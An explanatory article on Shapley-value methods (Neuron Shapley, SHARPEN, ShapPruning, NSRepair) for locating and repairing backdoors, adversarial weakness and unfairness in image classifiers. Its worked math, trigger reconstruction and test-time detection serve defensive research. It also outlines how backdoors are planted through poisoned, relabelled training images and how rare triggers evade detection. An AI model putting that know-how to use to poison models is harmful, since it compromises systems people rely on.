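# Using SHAP values to find the weights behind a neural network's faults

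## What it means to locate a fault in a network

Fault localisation in a neural network means finding which parts of the network produce an unwanted behaviour, so that an engineer can change those parts and leave the rest alone. One family of methods scores the parts with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the participants. Machine-learning practitioners know the rule mostly through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced this framework for explaining single predictions. Later researchers applied the same arithmetic to the units inside a network, hoping that the highest-scoring units would be the right ones to change.

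### Weights, neurons, filters and layers

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each class of object. Its basic computing unit is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function $f$:

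$$y = f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The result $y$ is the neuron's activation. It depends on the input, while the weights and bias do not. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every activation from the previous layer.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small block of weights, the filter, slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. One filter therefore produces a whole map of activations. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, which presents a repair system called SHARPEN, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "faulty neuron" for both a filter with its weights and a single unit in a fully connected layer. This wider usage is convenient because in both cases the repairer has a group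 of weights to change.

A training procedure sets these weights by running the network on many labelled examples and adjusting each weight so that the outputs come closer to the labels. Ordinary debugging helps little because nobody writes the weights by hand. *DeepLocalize* (2021) contrasts regular programs, which express their logic as control flow, with networks, which express it through weights and activation functions. A programmer whose loan software rejects everyone over sixty can search the source code for a comparison with 60. If a network trained on old loan records does the same, the behaviour may come from small contributions by thousands of weights, none of which represents age on its own.

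Software engineers also use "fault localisation" for deep learning to mean finding faults in how a network is trained. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) sorts the root causes of such faults into the program code, the framework underneath it and the training data. These faults are hard to locate. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) gives a best average recall of 0.31 and a best precision of 0.23 for existing tools, measured against benchmarks that accept only one correct repair per fault. The Shapley methods are applied after training, when the training data may be unavailable and the repairer has only the weights to work on.

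### Three faults and how to measure them

In this line of work, a fault is a measurable, unwanted behaviour of a trained network. Sun and colleagues address backdoors, adversarial weakness and unfairness. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) list another fault, violations of safety properties, alongside backdoor and adversarial attacks.

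A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training images and labels them as a target class, and the trained network then classifies any input with the trigger as that class. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) describes one set-up in which the trigger was a coloured square that covered about 1% of the image and appeared in 1% of the training images. Such a network performs normally on clean images, so a good score on an ordinary test set is no evidence that the network is free of a backdoor.

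Adversarial weakness needs no tampering with training. Here the attacker takes an input that the network classifies correctly and alters it very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the answer changes. One measure serves for both attacks. Sun and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of attacked inputs that the network $f$ assigns to the attacker's class $t$:

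$$\text{Rate} = \frac{|\{x \in X_{\text{attack}} : f(x) = t\}|}{|X_{\text{attack}}|}$$

For a backdoor (where the rate is written BSR), $X_{\text{attack}}$ holds triggered inputs whose true class is not $t$, because inputs that belong to $t$ would inflate the rate. For adversarial weakness, it holds altered versions of inputs that the network originally classified correctly. The rate counts only inputs that the network classifies as $t$, so a repaired network can have an attack success rate of zero while still misclassifying every triggered stop sign as something other than $t$.

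Unfairness is harder to pin down. Sun and colleagues define it through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the network's predictions for two groups, say men and women. If the network approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the divergence is about 0.08 (with natural logarithms), and it falls to zero when the two approval rates match. It does not depend on whether the approvals are correct. When Sun and colleagues describe their experiments, however, they refer to individual fairness, a different requirement that compares predictions for people who differ only in the sensitive attribute. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, instead measured a gender classifier's accuracy on a set of faces with equal numbers from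 four groups defined by gender and race. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so two papers that both report repairing "unfairness" may have repaired different things.

### Finding the suspects and changing them

Localisation ranks layers, neurons or weights by their responsibility for the fault. Repair then changes the network by removing the highest-ranked components or giving them new weights. Sun and colleagues set two conditions for the repaired network $f'$. The measured violation must fall to a chosen threshold, $V(f') \le \tau$, and accuracy on clean inputs may drop by no more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon_{\text{acc}}$. Without the accuracy condition, a useless network that labels every input "dog" would count as repaired, because it has no backdoor to "airplane".

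A short list of suspects helps with both conditions. A fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons, each with 1,000 inputs, has 1,001,000 weights and biases, and a search for better values has to cover all of them. Limiting the search to ten suspect neurons leaves 10,010. The reduction is even larger for SHARPEN, whose search procedure tracks how pairs of adjustments are related. It has about 50 million pairs to track for the ten suspects, compared with some 500 billion for the whole layer. Sun and colleagues state that localising the fault first makes their search feasible.

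Narrowing a fault down to fewer neurons also puts less of the network's normal behaviour at risk, because neurons that take part in a fault usually also take part in something useful. Fine Pruning, an earlier backdoor defence, selects neurons by how they activate on clean images. Guan and colleagues report that it may have to remove 70% of all neurons, compared with about 1% for their own Shapley-based method.

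All this rests on the empirical assumption that a few parts of a network are responsible for a given behavior. The assumption holds up well for ordinary accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a well-known image classifier, and switched off the ten with the highest Shapley values, which cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Switching off the top twenty cut it to 8%, whereas switching off twenty at random changed nothing. However, this does not guarantee that responsibility for faults is equally concentrated. The 1% figure for backdoors is more relevant, though it comes from attacks that the researchers had planted themselves.

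### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for games in which players earn something together. Let $N$ be the set of players and let $V(S)$ be what a subset $S$ achieves without the others. When the players are neurons, $V(S)$ is a measure of the network, such as its accuracy or attack success rate, with only the neurons in $S$ switched on. Ghorbani and Zou switch a filter off by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images, and do not retrain the rest of the network.

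Now suppose the neurons join the network one at a time. Each arrival changes $V$ by some amount, the neuron's marginal contribution, and that amount depends on who is already there. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders of joining, which comes to the same as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

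The sum runs over every subset that lacks $i$. The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of such subsets of the same size, so the formula first averages within each size and then across sizes.

This rule is the only way of dividing the credit that has four properties, including these three. A neuron that never changes $V$, whichever others are present, gets zero. Symmetry means that two neurons that are interchangeable in every subset get the same value. Additivity means that if $V$ is the sum of two measures, a neuron's value is the sum of its values under each. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that are not allowed to share their test data. Each can compute the neurons' scores on its own patients, and someone else can add up the scores. When the measure is attack success minus clean accuracy, as in Ghorbani and Zou's adversarial experiment, additivity also means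 that a neuron's score is its contribution to attack success minus its contribution to clean accuracy.

The remaining property, efficiency, requires the values to add up to $V(N) - V(\varnothing)$, the difference in score between the full network and one with every neuron off. Ghorbani and Zou write the total as $V(N)$, which is exact only if the empty network scores zero. Its accuracy can still be above zero, so *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) equates the empty set with random performance. If a ten-class classifier is right 90% of the time and guessing would be right 10% of the time, its neurons' values add up to 80 percentage points.

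These are properties of a fair division. None of them concerns the effect of removing a neuron from the full network, which is what someone repairing the network wants to know.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring the network on every subset of its neurons, and a network of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets. Twenty neurons already require 1,048,576 measurements, and for Inception-v3's filters the count has more than 5,000 digits. All practical methods therefore estimate the values, either by switching neurons off in a sample of random orders or, much faster, by passing differences backwards through the network with Deep SHAP.

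### Features as players, neurons as players

In SHAP's usual role, the players are the features of an input, such as the pixels of an image or the age and income on a loan form. In Lundberg and Lee's framework, $V(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the scores divide up one prediction for one input. A bank can use these scores to tell an applicant that it refused her loan because of her low income, but they don't identify which weights to change.

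Neuron Shapley uses a different game, in which the players are parts of the network and $V$ is a measurement over a whole set of inputs. A neuron's score therefore measures how much it contributes to the network's general behaviour.

SHARPEN falls somewhere between the two. It treats the activations of one layer as input features and uses Deep SHAP to score them for a given input. Ghorbani and Zou had considered treating a layer this way but rejected it because the scores miss interactions between neurons in different layers. Sun and colleagues reply, in effect, that Deep SHAP passes its scores back from the output through all the later layers and so captures a neuron's influence on the whole network. This answers only part of the objection. The scores do reflect how later layers process an activation, but the Shapley game for one layer never includes a case in which a neuron in that layer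 and a neuron in another are both switched off. Such cases matter when either neuron can compensate for the loss of the other.

### A backdoor with a spare

A network of three neurons shows why. Neuron A or neuron B alone is enough for the backdoor to work, and C has no effect on it. Let $V(S)$ be the attack success rate, which is 1 if $S$ contains A, B or both, and 0 otherwise.

The obvious test, switching off one neuron at a time and measuring how far the rate falls, cannot distinguish A and B, which cause the fault, from C, which does not. With A off, B still carries the backdoor, so the rate stays at 1 and A scores $1 - 1 = 0$. B also scores 0, because A still carries the backdoor when B is off. C scores 0 too, which is correct for C.

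We compute the Shapley values by going through the six orders in which the neurons can be added and noting which neuron's addition raises the rate from 0 to 1.

| Order of joining | Neuron that turns the backdoor on |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | B |
| B, C, A | B |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

A does so in three of the six orders and B in the other three, so A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2, and C has 0. The subset formula gives the same values. For A, the empty set contributes 1, {C} contributes 1/2, and the two sets that contain B contribute 0. These add up to 1½, and dividing by 3 gives 1/2. The three Shapley values sum to 1, the full attack success rate, as efficiency requires.

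So the Shapley values identify the right neurons where the one-at-a-time test identifies none, but they poorly predict what removal will do. If a repairer takes A's score to mean that A accounts for half the backdoor and removes only A, the attack success rate stays at 1. It falls to 0 only if the repairer removes both A and B. Removing the K highest-scoring neurons (the top-K) therefore fails at K = 1 and succeeds at K = 2.

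If the network is changed so that the backdoor needs both A and B, their Shapley values stay the same, because whichever is added later turns the backdoor on, and each comes later in three of the six orders. Yet removing A alone now fully repairs the network, which it did not do before. The one-at-a-time test, useless in the earlier case, now distinguishes the two cases because it gives A and B a score of 1 each. It would therefore help a repairer to check both the Shapley values and the one-at-a-time scores.

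Philosophers of causation have long discussed spares of this kind. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it, so taking away just one throw would have changed nothing. Mueller (2024) applies this example to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls such redundancy a ubiquitous feature of neural networks. Mueller writes that redundancy in a loose sense is common, but that no one had yet shown a group of components in a large language model to be fully interchangeable. Causes in a network more often add up, he writes, so each has a measurable effect of its own. The perfect spare is therefore best seen as the extreme end of a range. Partial spares are enough to make scores too low when components are tested one at a time. Researchers still use those scores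 because testing every combination of neurons is computationally intractable, as *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) points out.

### From Neuron Shapley to SHARPEN and NSRepair

Others had tried using Shapley values to prune small networks before Ghorbani and Zou published Neuron Shapley in 2020. Their method estimated the values for networks with thousands of filters, and they used the scores to switch off filters responsible for unfair behaviour and vulnerability to adversarial attacks. In December 2021, Guan and colleagues applied the idea to backdoors with ShapPruning, which takes the attack success rate as $V$ and prunes the neurons with the largest values. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) took the same approach.

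Two systems from 2026 go beyond scoring and also search for better weights or settings. SHARPEN, from April, uses Deep SHAP instead of repeatedly switching components off, and it adjusts the weights of suspect components rather than deleting those components. *Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NSRepair, which computes a Shapley value for each neuron and then treats correcting the defect and preserving performance as separate objectives of one optimisation. Du and colleagues tested it on four repair tasks against seven specialised methods.

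## Choosing the inputs, the measure and the reference for comparison

All of these systems rank neurons, but the repairer's choices can change which neurons come out on top, even for the same network and fault. She has to choose inputs that show the fault (the violating set) and inputs on which the network behaves correctly (the benign set). She also chooses the quantity that the scores divide among the neurons and, if she uses Deep SHAP, the baseline inputs.

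### What to measure, and on which inputs

Suppose a backdoored network receives a stop sign with the trigger on it, and gives the attacker's class a score of 9 and "stop sign" a score of 4. One neuron contributes 3 of the 9 points. If the measure is the score for the attacker's class, the neuron gets credit for those 3 points. If the measure is attack success, switching the neuron off changes nothing, because the attacker's class still wins by 6 to 4. A second neuron that adds 3 points to every class would get the same credit under the score, although it has no effect on which class wins. Converting the scores to probabilities removes the second neuron's credit but not the first's, because switching off the first neuron lowers the probability of the attacker's class from 99% to 88% if these are the only two classes, even though that class still wins.

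Attack success is closer to what a repairer cares about, and Guan and colleagues use it in ShapPruning. However, it is a rate over many inputs, and for a single image it can only be 0 or 1. Deep SHAP explains a numerical output for one input at a time, so SHARPEN has to use an output of the network instead.

A measure of the attack alone also ignores whatever else a neuron does. Ghorbani and Zou accounted for this in their adversarial experiment by subtracting clean accuracy, but this can give very different neurons the same score. A neuron that contributes 0.30 to attack success and 0.25 to accuracy gets 0.05, and so does a neuron that contributes 0.05 to the attack and nothing to accuracy. When Guan and colleagues have no clean images, they compute the two Shapley values separately and look for neurons that rank high for the attack and low for accuracy. A neuron that helps accuracy in some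 combinations and hurts it in others can average near zero and seem not to matter for accuracy, so *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* uses the average size of the neuron's contributions to accuracy, whatever their sign.

The choice of measure can determine whether a fault is visible. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a model to predict deaths from 1999–2008 health-survey data and tested it on data from 2009–2014. They planted an error by recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms in the last two survey rounds. When they explained the model's predictions, the scores for weight kept much the same shape as in training, so the error would have been easy to miss. They then explained the loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is. Among people who had died, the scores now showed that the inflated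 weights caused many misclassifications. The scores for survivors showed no such harm, because the model treated higher weight as protective and the error only made its correct predictions more confident. This study scored the input features of a model built from decision trees, but someone scoring neurons to repair a network could also miss a fault by choosing a poor measure or inputs on which the fault does no damage.

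Unfairness between groups raises a further difficulty, because it can't be measured on a single input. The repairer needs inputs from both groups, or pairs of records that differ only in the sensitive attribute. She could avoid this by looking for the neurons behind wrong predictions in general and considering fairness only when she changes them. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) presents a repair method tested on four image and four tabular datasets. Its ablation study, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, supports measuring fairness during localisation as well as repair.

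### The baseline

Deep SHAP scores differences from a baseline. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x_i^b)$$

where $x_i$ is its value in the example being explained and $x_i^b$ its value in the baseline. Take a black pixel, with value 0 and weight −2. Against an all-black baseline its score is $-2 \times (0 - 0) = 0$, whatever the weight. Against a baseline in which the pixel is mid-grey, with value 0.5, its score is +1.

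Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters in a real network. They trained an image classifier to 75.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and explained its predictions using first a black image as the baseline and then 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels got little of the credit with the black baseline, even though the pictures had many of them, but a large share with the training images. Two other attribution methods showed the same bias. The researchers judged the second set of scores more sensible partly by eye, since nobody knew which pixels the network relied on, but there is little doubt from the arithmetic that a black baseline hides the contribution of black pixels.

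With many baseline inputs, Deep SHAP explains the example against each one in turn and averages the results:

$$\phi(f, x) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x^b \in D} \phi(f, x, x^b)$$

Here $D$ is the set of baselines. An earlier version of the method averaged the baselines first and compared the example with the average. This is quicker, but it gives a different answer for non-linear models. For example, suppose a unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is 2 and the baselines are −1 and 1, the output is 2 above its value at the first baseline and 1 above its value at the second, so the average score is 1.5. Comparing the input with the average baseline, 0, gives a score of 2.

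No baseline suits every purpose. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues explained a network's estimate of the risk that a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex mattered most. Compared with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more, because an active man of 74 is unusual among his peers. The first comparison explains why his risk differs from the average person's, and the second why it differs from that of other older men. To choose such comparison groups automatically, the researchers clustered people by age and sex. The resulting baseline did much better than the general one when they replaced features, in order of importance, with the average values for older men. Because this test also used older men as its reference, it shows that the scores suit that group but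 gives no reason to prefer the baseline for other purposes.

The same issue arises when the players are neurons. In SHARPEN's worked example, the fault is a backdoor that makes the network classify images with a trigger as a type of fish, and the benign images used as the baseline all show springer spaniels. A triggered photograph of a truck differs from them in both the trigger and the subject, so neurons that respond to wheels could score highly. A repairer who has the trigger can avoid this by using the same photograph without it as the baseline, so that only the trigger differs. Methods that switch neurons off must similarly choose what value an "off" neuron takes. Ghorbani and Zou use the neuron's average output, which serves as a baseline.

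### When the trigger is unknown

A defender who downloads a network usually has no triggered images, and without them she cannot measure attack success. Guan and colleagues reconstruct a trigger from the network itself, using a technique from an earlier defence, Neural Cleanse. For every class $c$, they look for a small alteration that makes the network assign any image to $c$. The alteration has two parts. A pattern $T_c$ gives the colours, and a mask $M_c$ determines where and how strongly the pattern covers the image $a$:

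$$a_c = (1 - M_c) \odot a + M_c \odot T_c$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original image remains, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search adjusts both parts to minimise

$$CE(y_c, f(a_c)) + \lambda\, |M_c|_1$$

over the available clean images. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network does not assign the altered image to $c$. The second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts.

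For any class, a large enough alteration will make the network assign any photograph to that class. For example, the network will classify a photograph as an aeroplane if a large enough picture of an aeroplane is pasted over it. A small alteration should be enough for the attacker's class, because training has already given the network a shortcut to it. The defender therefore compares the mask sizes across classes and looks for one that is abnormally small.

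Suppose ten classes give mask sizes of 20, 82, 88, 92, 96, 104, 108, 115, 130 and 400. The median is 100. The search probably failed to converge for the class at 400, and a test for outliers in both directions would flag it. Guan and colleagues ran into such false alarms, so they use only the masks below the median. Those masks are 80, 18, 12, 8 and 4 below the median, and the median of these distances is 12. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying 12 by 1.4826 gives an estimate of their standard deviation, 17.8. The smallest mask lies 4.5 standard deviations below the median, past the cut-off of 1.96 for 95% confidence, and the next smallest lies only about one below. The defender concludes that the network has a backdoor and that the first class is its target.

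The reconstructed triggers appeared in about the right place but differed from the real ones in shape and colour. Guan and colleagues attribute this to having only one clean image per class and to the penalty on size, which makes the reconstructions too small. To measure the effect of these differences, they repeated the whole defence with the attackers' original triggers. On CIFAR-10, attack success after repair was 0.06% with the reconstructed trigger and 0.03% with the original. For an attack that used a pair of glasses as its trigger, it was 0.60% with the reconstruction and 0.08% with the original, and accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower with the reconstruction. The reconstruction also worked for two attacks that vary the trigger from image to image, although no single mask can reproduce such triggers.

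These figures come from networks that Guan and colleagues pruned and then trained a little further on the clean images, so they don't show that the two triggers led to the same neuron scores. A reconstructed trigger may also exploit weaknesses that the network would have had without any attack, and the Shapley values would then attribute the backdoor to the neurons behind those weaknesses. Reconstructing the trigger is slow, too. On a set of traffic signs, it took 671 seconds, while estimating the Shapley values took 586.

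### When there are no clean images

Guan and colleagues also consider a defender who has the network but no images. They recover substitute training images from the network's batch-normalisation layers. During training, these layers rescale activations to keep their average and spread steady, and store the running mean and variance of the activations they receive. These statistics remain in the finished network as a rough record of its training data.

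To recover an image of a class $y$, the defender adjusts the pixels of an artificial image $x$ to minimise

$$L(x) = \alpha\, CE(f(x), y) + \beta\, L_{bn}(x) + \gamma\, L_{pr}(x)$$

The first term favours images that the network classifies as $y$. The term $L_{bn}$ adds up, over all batch-normalisation layers, how far the mean and variance of the artificial images' activations lie from the stored values. Guan and colleagues expect these stored values to describe mostly clean images, because an attacker poisons only a small part of the training data. The last term, $L_{pr}$, penalises abrupt changes between pixels and extreme values, which real photographs seldom have. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms.

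The recovered images then replace clean ones for reconstructing the trigger and scoring the neurons. Everything the method uses now comes from the suspect network, and errors in the images can carry over into the trigger and then into the scores. The method still removed the backdoor, with attack success of at most 0.90% in the three cases Guan and colleagues tried, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.51% to 83.04%. In the experiment with one real image per class, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. That experiment used a different network architecture, so the lack of real images may not explain the whole difference. Guan and colleagues introduced the separate accuracy scores to limit this loss of accuracy.

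The method also requires batch-normalisation layers, which some networks lack. VGG19, one of the two main architectures in the 2023 test-time study, had none.

### When poisoned inputs arrive only in use

An attacker has to send triggered inputs to use a backdoor, and these can give a defender the examples of the trigger she lacks. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* deals with a network already in service. The defender has a batch of 100 unlabeled images, ten of which carry a trigger, but she does not know which ones.

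A defender without labels cannot measure accuracy or attack success in the usual way, but can use the network's own predictions as labels. "Accuracy" then means agreement with the unrepaired network's predictions, including its mistakes. For a poisoned image, the predicted label is the attacker's class, so attack success becomes the share of poisoned images that still get that label after the defender switches neurons off.

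She first has to find the poisoned images. The defence takes each image in turn and prunes the neurons that it activates most strongly, sparing those with high Shapley values for the batch as a whole. It then counts how many predictions in the batch have changed:

$$\text{PCS} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[\text{prediction}_i \neq \text{prediction}'_i]$$

where the prime marks the pruned network. If the chosen image is poisoned, its most active neurons should include those that carry the backdoor. Pruning them changes the predictions for the other poisoned images too, and the count goes up. The six images with the highest counts form the violating set.

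With the scoring method held fixed, the success of pruning depended heavily on which images were in the violating set. Before the defence, seven backdoors in a network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average attack success rate of 88%. In an ablation, pruning by Shapley values brought the rate down to 2% with the six detected images as the violating set, but only to 65% with images picked at random from the batch, which also lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The random images worked almost as well as the detected ones against one or two attacks but were useless against several others. On VGG19, an existing detector, TeCo, could not tell poisoned images from clean ones, and the average attack success rate after pruning was 66%, compared with less than 3% with the new detector.

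An attacker can make detection harder by rarely sending triggered images. The researchers tested a rate of 1%, with some batches entirely clean. They pooled twenty batches and used both detectors, which reduced attack success to 5.7%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.5%. The defence also has to wait for poisoned inputs, so the first attacks reach a network that still has its backdoor.

### SHARPEN's clean reference model

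SHARPEN's backdoor procedure assumes access to images with the attacker's actual trigger and to a clean reference model, which is a version of the same network without the backdoor. Deep SHAP scores each neuron in both networks, using the same triggered image and the same benign baseline, and SHARPEN ranks neurons by how much their two scores differ.

The second network helps control for differences between the images. The truck above differs from the spaniels whichever network processes them, so neurons that respond to wheels should get similar scores in both networks and drop out of the comparison. The remaining differences in scores should be due to whatever separates the two networks.

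A defender who has a clean version of the network can usually use it and throw the faulty one away. One of the few exceptions is a company that kept an old copy of a network that a contractor later trained further, and that wants to repair the new version to keep its improvements. Training a new clean network as a reference would not help, even for someone with enough data, because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Neuron 42 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 42 in another that started from different random weights. Comparing neurons one by one makes sense only if one network descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor.

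In SHARPEN's experiments, the researchers trained a clean network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then added 10% of backdoor images to the training set and trained the same network for ten more epochs to produce the faulty one. The two networks therefore differ by both the backdoor and ten epochs of further training, during which every weight could change for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

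The missing control is a network that gets the ten extra epochs without the backdoor. It should start from the same clean model and use the same settings, with the added images present but without triggers and with their true labels. Write $S$ for a neuron's score in each network. Then

$$S_{\text{faulty}} - S_{\text{clean}} = (S_{\text{faulty}} - S_{\text{control}}) + (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{clean}})$$

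The first bracket is the part due to poisoning, and the second is the part due to extra training. SHARPEN ranks by the size of the total. Some invented scores show how this can mislead:

| | Clean | Control | Faulty | Faulty minus clean | Faulty minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Neuron B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

SHARPEN would rank A first, although almost all of A's change comes from the extra training. Using the control as the reference would put B first. One control run would not be quite enough, because training is partly random, for example in the order of the images. Several runs would show how much scores vary between networks without a backdoor, and a neuron would be suspect only if its change clearly exceeded that variation.

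The size of the second bracket is unknown without the control, but the figures for the traffic-sign network are somewhat concerning. In SHARPEN's adversarial experiments, a network of that type had an accuracy of 98.98% before repair. The three backdoored versions had between 86.08% and 87.93%. If they started from that network, the ten epochs lowered their accuracy on ordinary images by eleven to thirteen points, and neurons involved in that drop would also show changed scores. For the CIFAR-10 network, the corresponding gap is less than two points.

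Adversarial weakness and unfairness need no attacker in training, so even in the laboratory there is usually no earlier version of the network without the fault. SHARPEN does not make clear what reference it uses for these faults. It changes the violating set and the measure for each task, pairing adversarial examples with their success rate and discriminatory inputs with the unfairness measure, but mentions no second network. Its general description contrasts violating inputs with benign ones, so the faulty network may be its own reference, with its scores on one set compared with its scores on the other. Using a single network would avoid the problem of extra training, but ordinary features such as wheels and spaniels would no longer cancel out, and the scores would depend heavily on how closely the two sets of inputs match.

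## Scoring neurons by switching them off

Once a repairer has chosen a measure and a set of inputs, she can estimate the neurons' Shapley values by switching neurons off and recording how the measure changes. She needs only the measure's value, so a simple count of correct answers will do. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) surveys 24 algorithms for scoring input features and describes a trade-off that also applies to neurons. Methods that treat the model as a black box are flexible, but their results vary from run to run and they are much slower than methods built for one type of model.

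### One random order at a time

Instead of covering every possible order, sampling uses a limited number of random ones and runs each backwards from the full network:

1. Draw a random order of the neurons and measure the full network.
2. Switch off the first neuron and measure again. The fall in the measure is that neuron's marginal contribution in this order.
3. Leave it off, switch off the next neuron, and continue to the end of the order.
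4. Repeat with new orders, and average the falls recorded for each neuron.

Take the three-neuron network in which A or B alone keeps the backdoor working and C plays no part. Three random orders might give these results:

| Order of switching off | Attack success rate, from full network to empty | Neuron that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | B |
| B, A, C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | A |
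| C, A, B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | B |

The estimates are now 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, although both true values are 1/2. More orders bring the estimates closer to 1/2, but slowly. The standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many orders.

### What "off" means

Switching a filter off by setting its output to zero removes its average output as well as its variation between images. Fixing the output at its average removes only the variation. Suppose a filter's output varies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and a neuron in the next layer doubles it, subtracts 9 and passes on the result if it is positive. When the filter outputs 5, the neuron outputs 1. Setting the filter to zero changes the result to −9, so the neuron outputs nothing for any image. Most of the damage comes from losing the constant 5, which carried no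 information about the image. If the filter is fixed at 5 instead, the neuron still outputs 1.

This is why Ghorbani and Zou replace a filter's output by its mean. Many others still use zeros. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) use them in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* to score neurons by their contribution to the change in a network's loss under small random noise. Fekete and Bjerva (2024) also use zeros in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, but they acknowledge that a model never encounters such values in normal use, which makes it hard to separate a component's importance from the harm done by the zeros.

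When the fault is a backdoor, the repairer should compute each neuron's average output on clean images, even though she measures attack success on triggered ones. A neuron might output 0.1 on clean images and 8 on triggered ones. Fixing it at 0.1 stops it from passing on the trigger. If it were fixed at its average over triggered images instead, it would output 8 for every image, so attack success would stay high and the neuron would score zero.

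### Stopping early and dropping settled neurons

A full order takes one measurement per neuron. Ghorbani and Zou ran 3,000 orders on Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters. Completing every order would have taken 51.6 million measurements, so they reduced the number in two ways.

The first is early truncation. Switching off about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random destroys its accuracy, and further removals change almost nothing. The algorithm therefore stops measuring once accuracy falls below a threshold, and records zero for every filter left in the order. This avoids about 90% of the measurements. The threshold has to allow for lucky guesses. Ghorbani and Zou set it at 60% for SqueezeNet, a smaller network they trained to tell men's faces from women's, because a broken network that always gives the more common answer is right on about 60% of their test images.

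When filters are removed in random order, each has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being removed while Inception-v3 still works. Otherwise, its contribution is close to zero. Its Shapley value is therefore about a tenth of its average effect in a network with at least 90% of its filters on. This makes the score suitable for repair, which is meant to remove only a few filters.

The second saving comes from the fact that Ghorbani and Zou only need to know which filters belong in the top 100. This resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of many slot machines in as few plays as possible. After each order, the algorithm computes a range for every filter that should contain its true value, and it keeps sampling a filter only while the 100th-largest estimate lies inside that range. For example, if the 100th-largest estimate is 0.004 and every range extends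 0.003 either side, a filter at 0.012 is safely in the top 100 and one at 0.000 is safely out, so the algorithm stops sampling both. It keeps sampling a filter at 0.003 because that filter's range includes 0.004.

The ranges come from the empirical Bernstein bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\phi_i - \hat{\phi}_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}_i\,\ln(2/\delta)}{t_i}} + \frac{7R\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3\,(t_i-1)}$$

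where $\hat{\phi}_i$ is the average of the $t_i$ changes recorded for filter $i$, $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is their variance and $R$ is the size of the range in which they can fall, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1. On SqueezeNet, the bandit rule needed on average only 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling took, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

However, the bound is very loose. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 3,000 samples, the second term alone is 0.0023, while the average value of an Inception-v3 filter is only about 0.00004 (0.74 divided by 17,216). The guarantee therefore covers only filters whose values stand out clearly from the rest, although the SqueezeNet comparison suggests that the estimates are more accurate than the bound implies.

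Even with both shortcuts, scoring Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report a total of about 45 million forward passes, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They used 3,000 orders, most of which ended before 1,500 removals, and that gives about 4.5 million measurements, each on a batch of 128 images.

### What Ghorbani and Zou found

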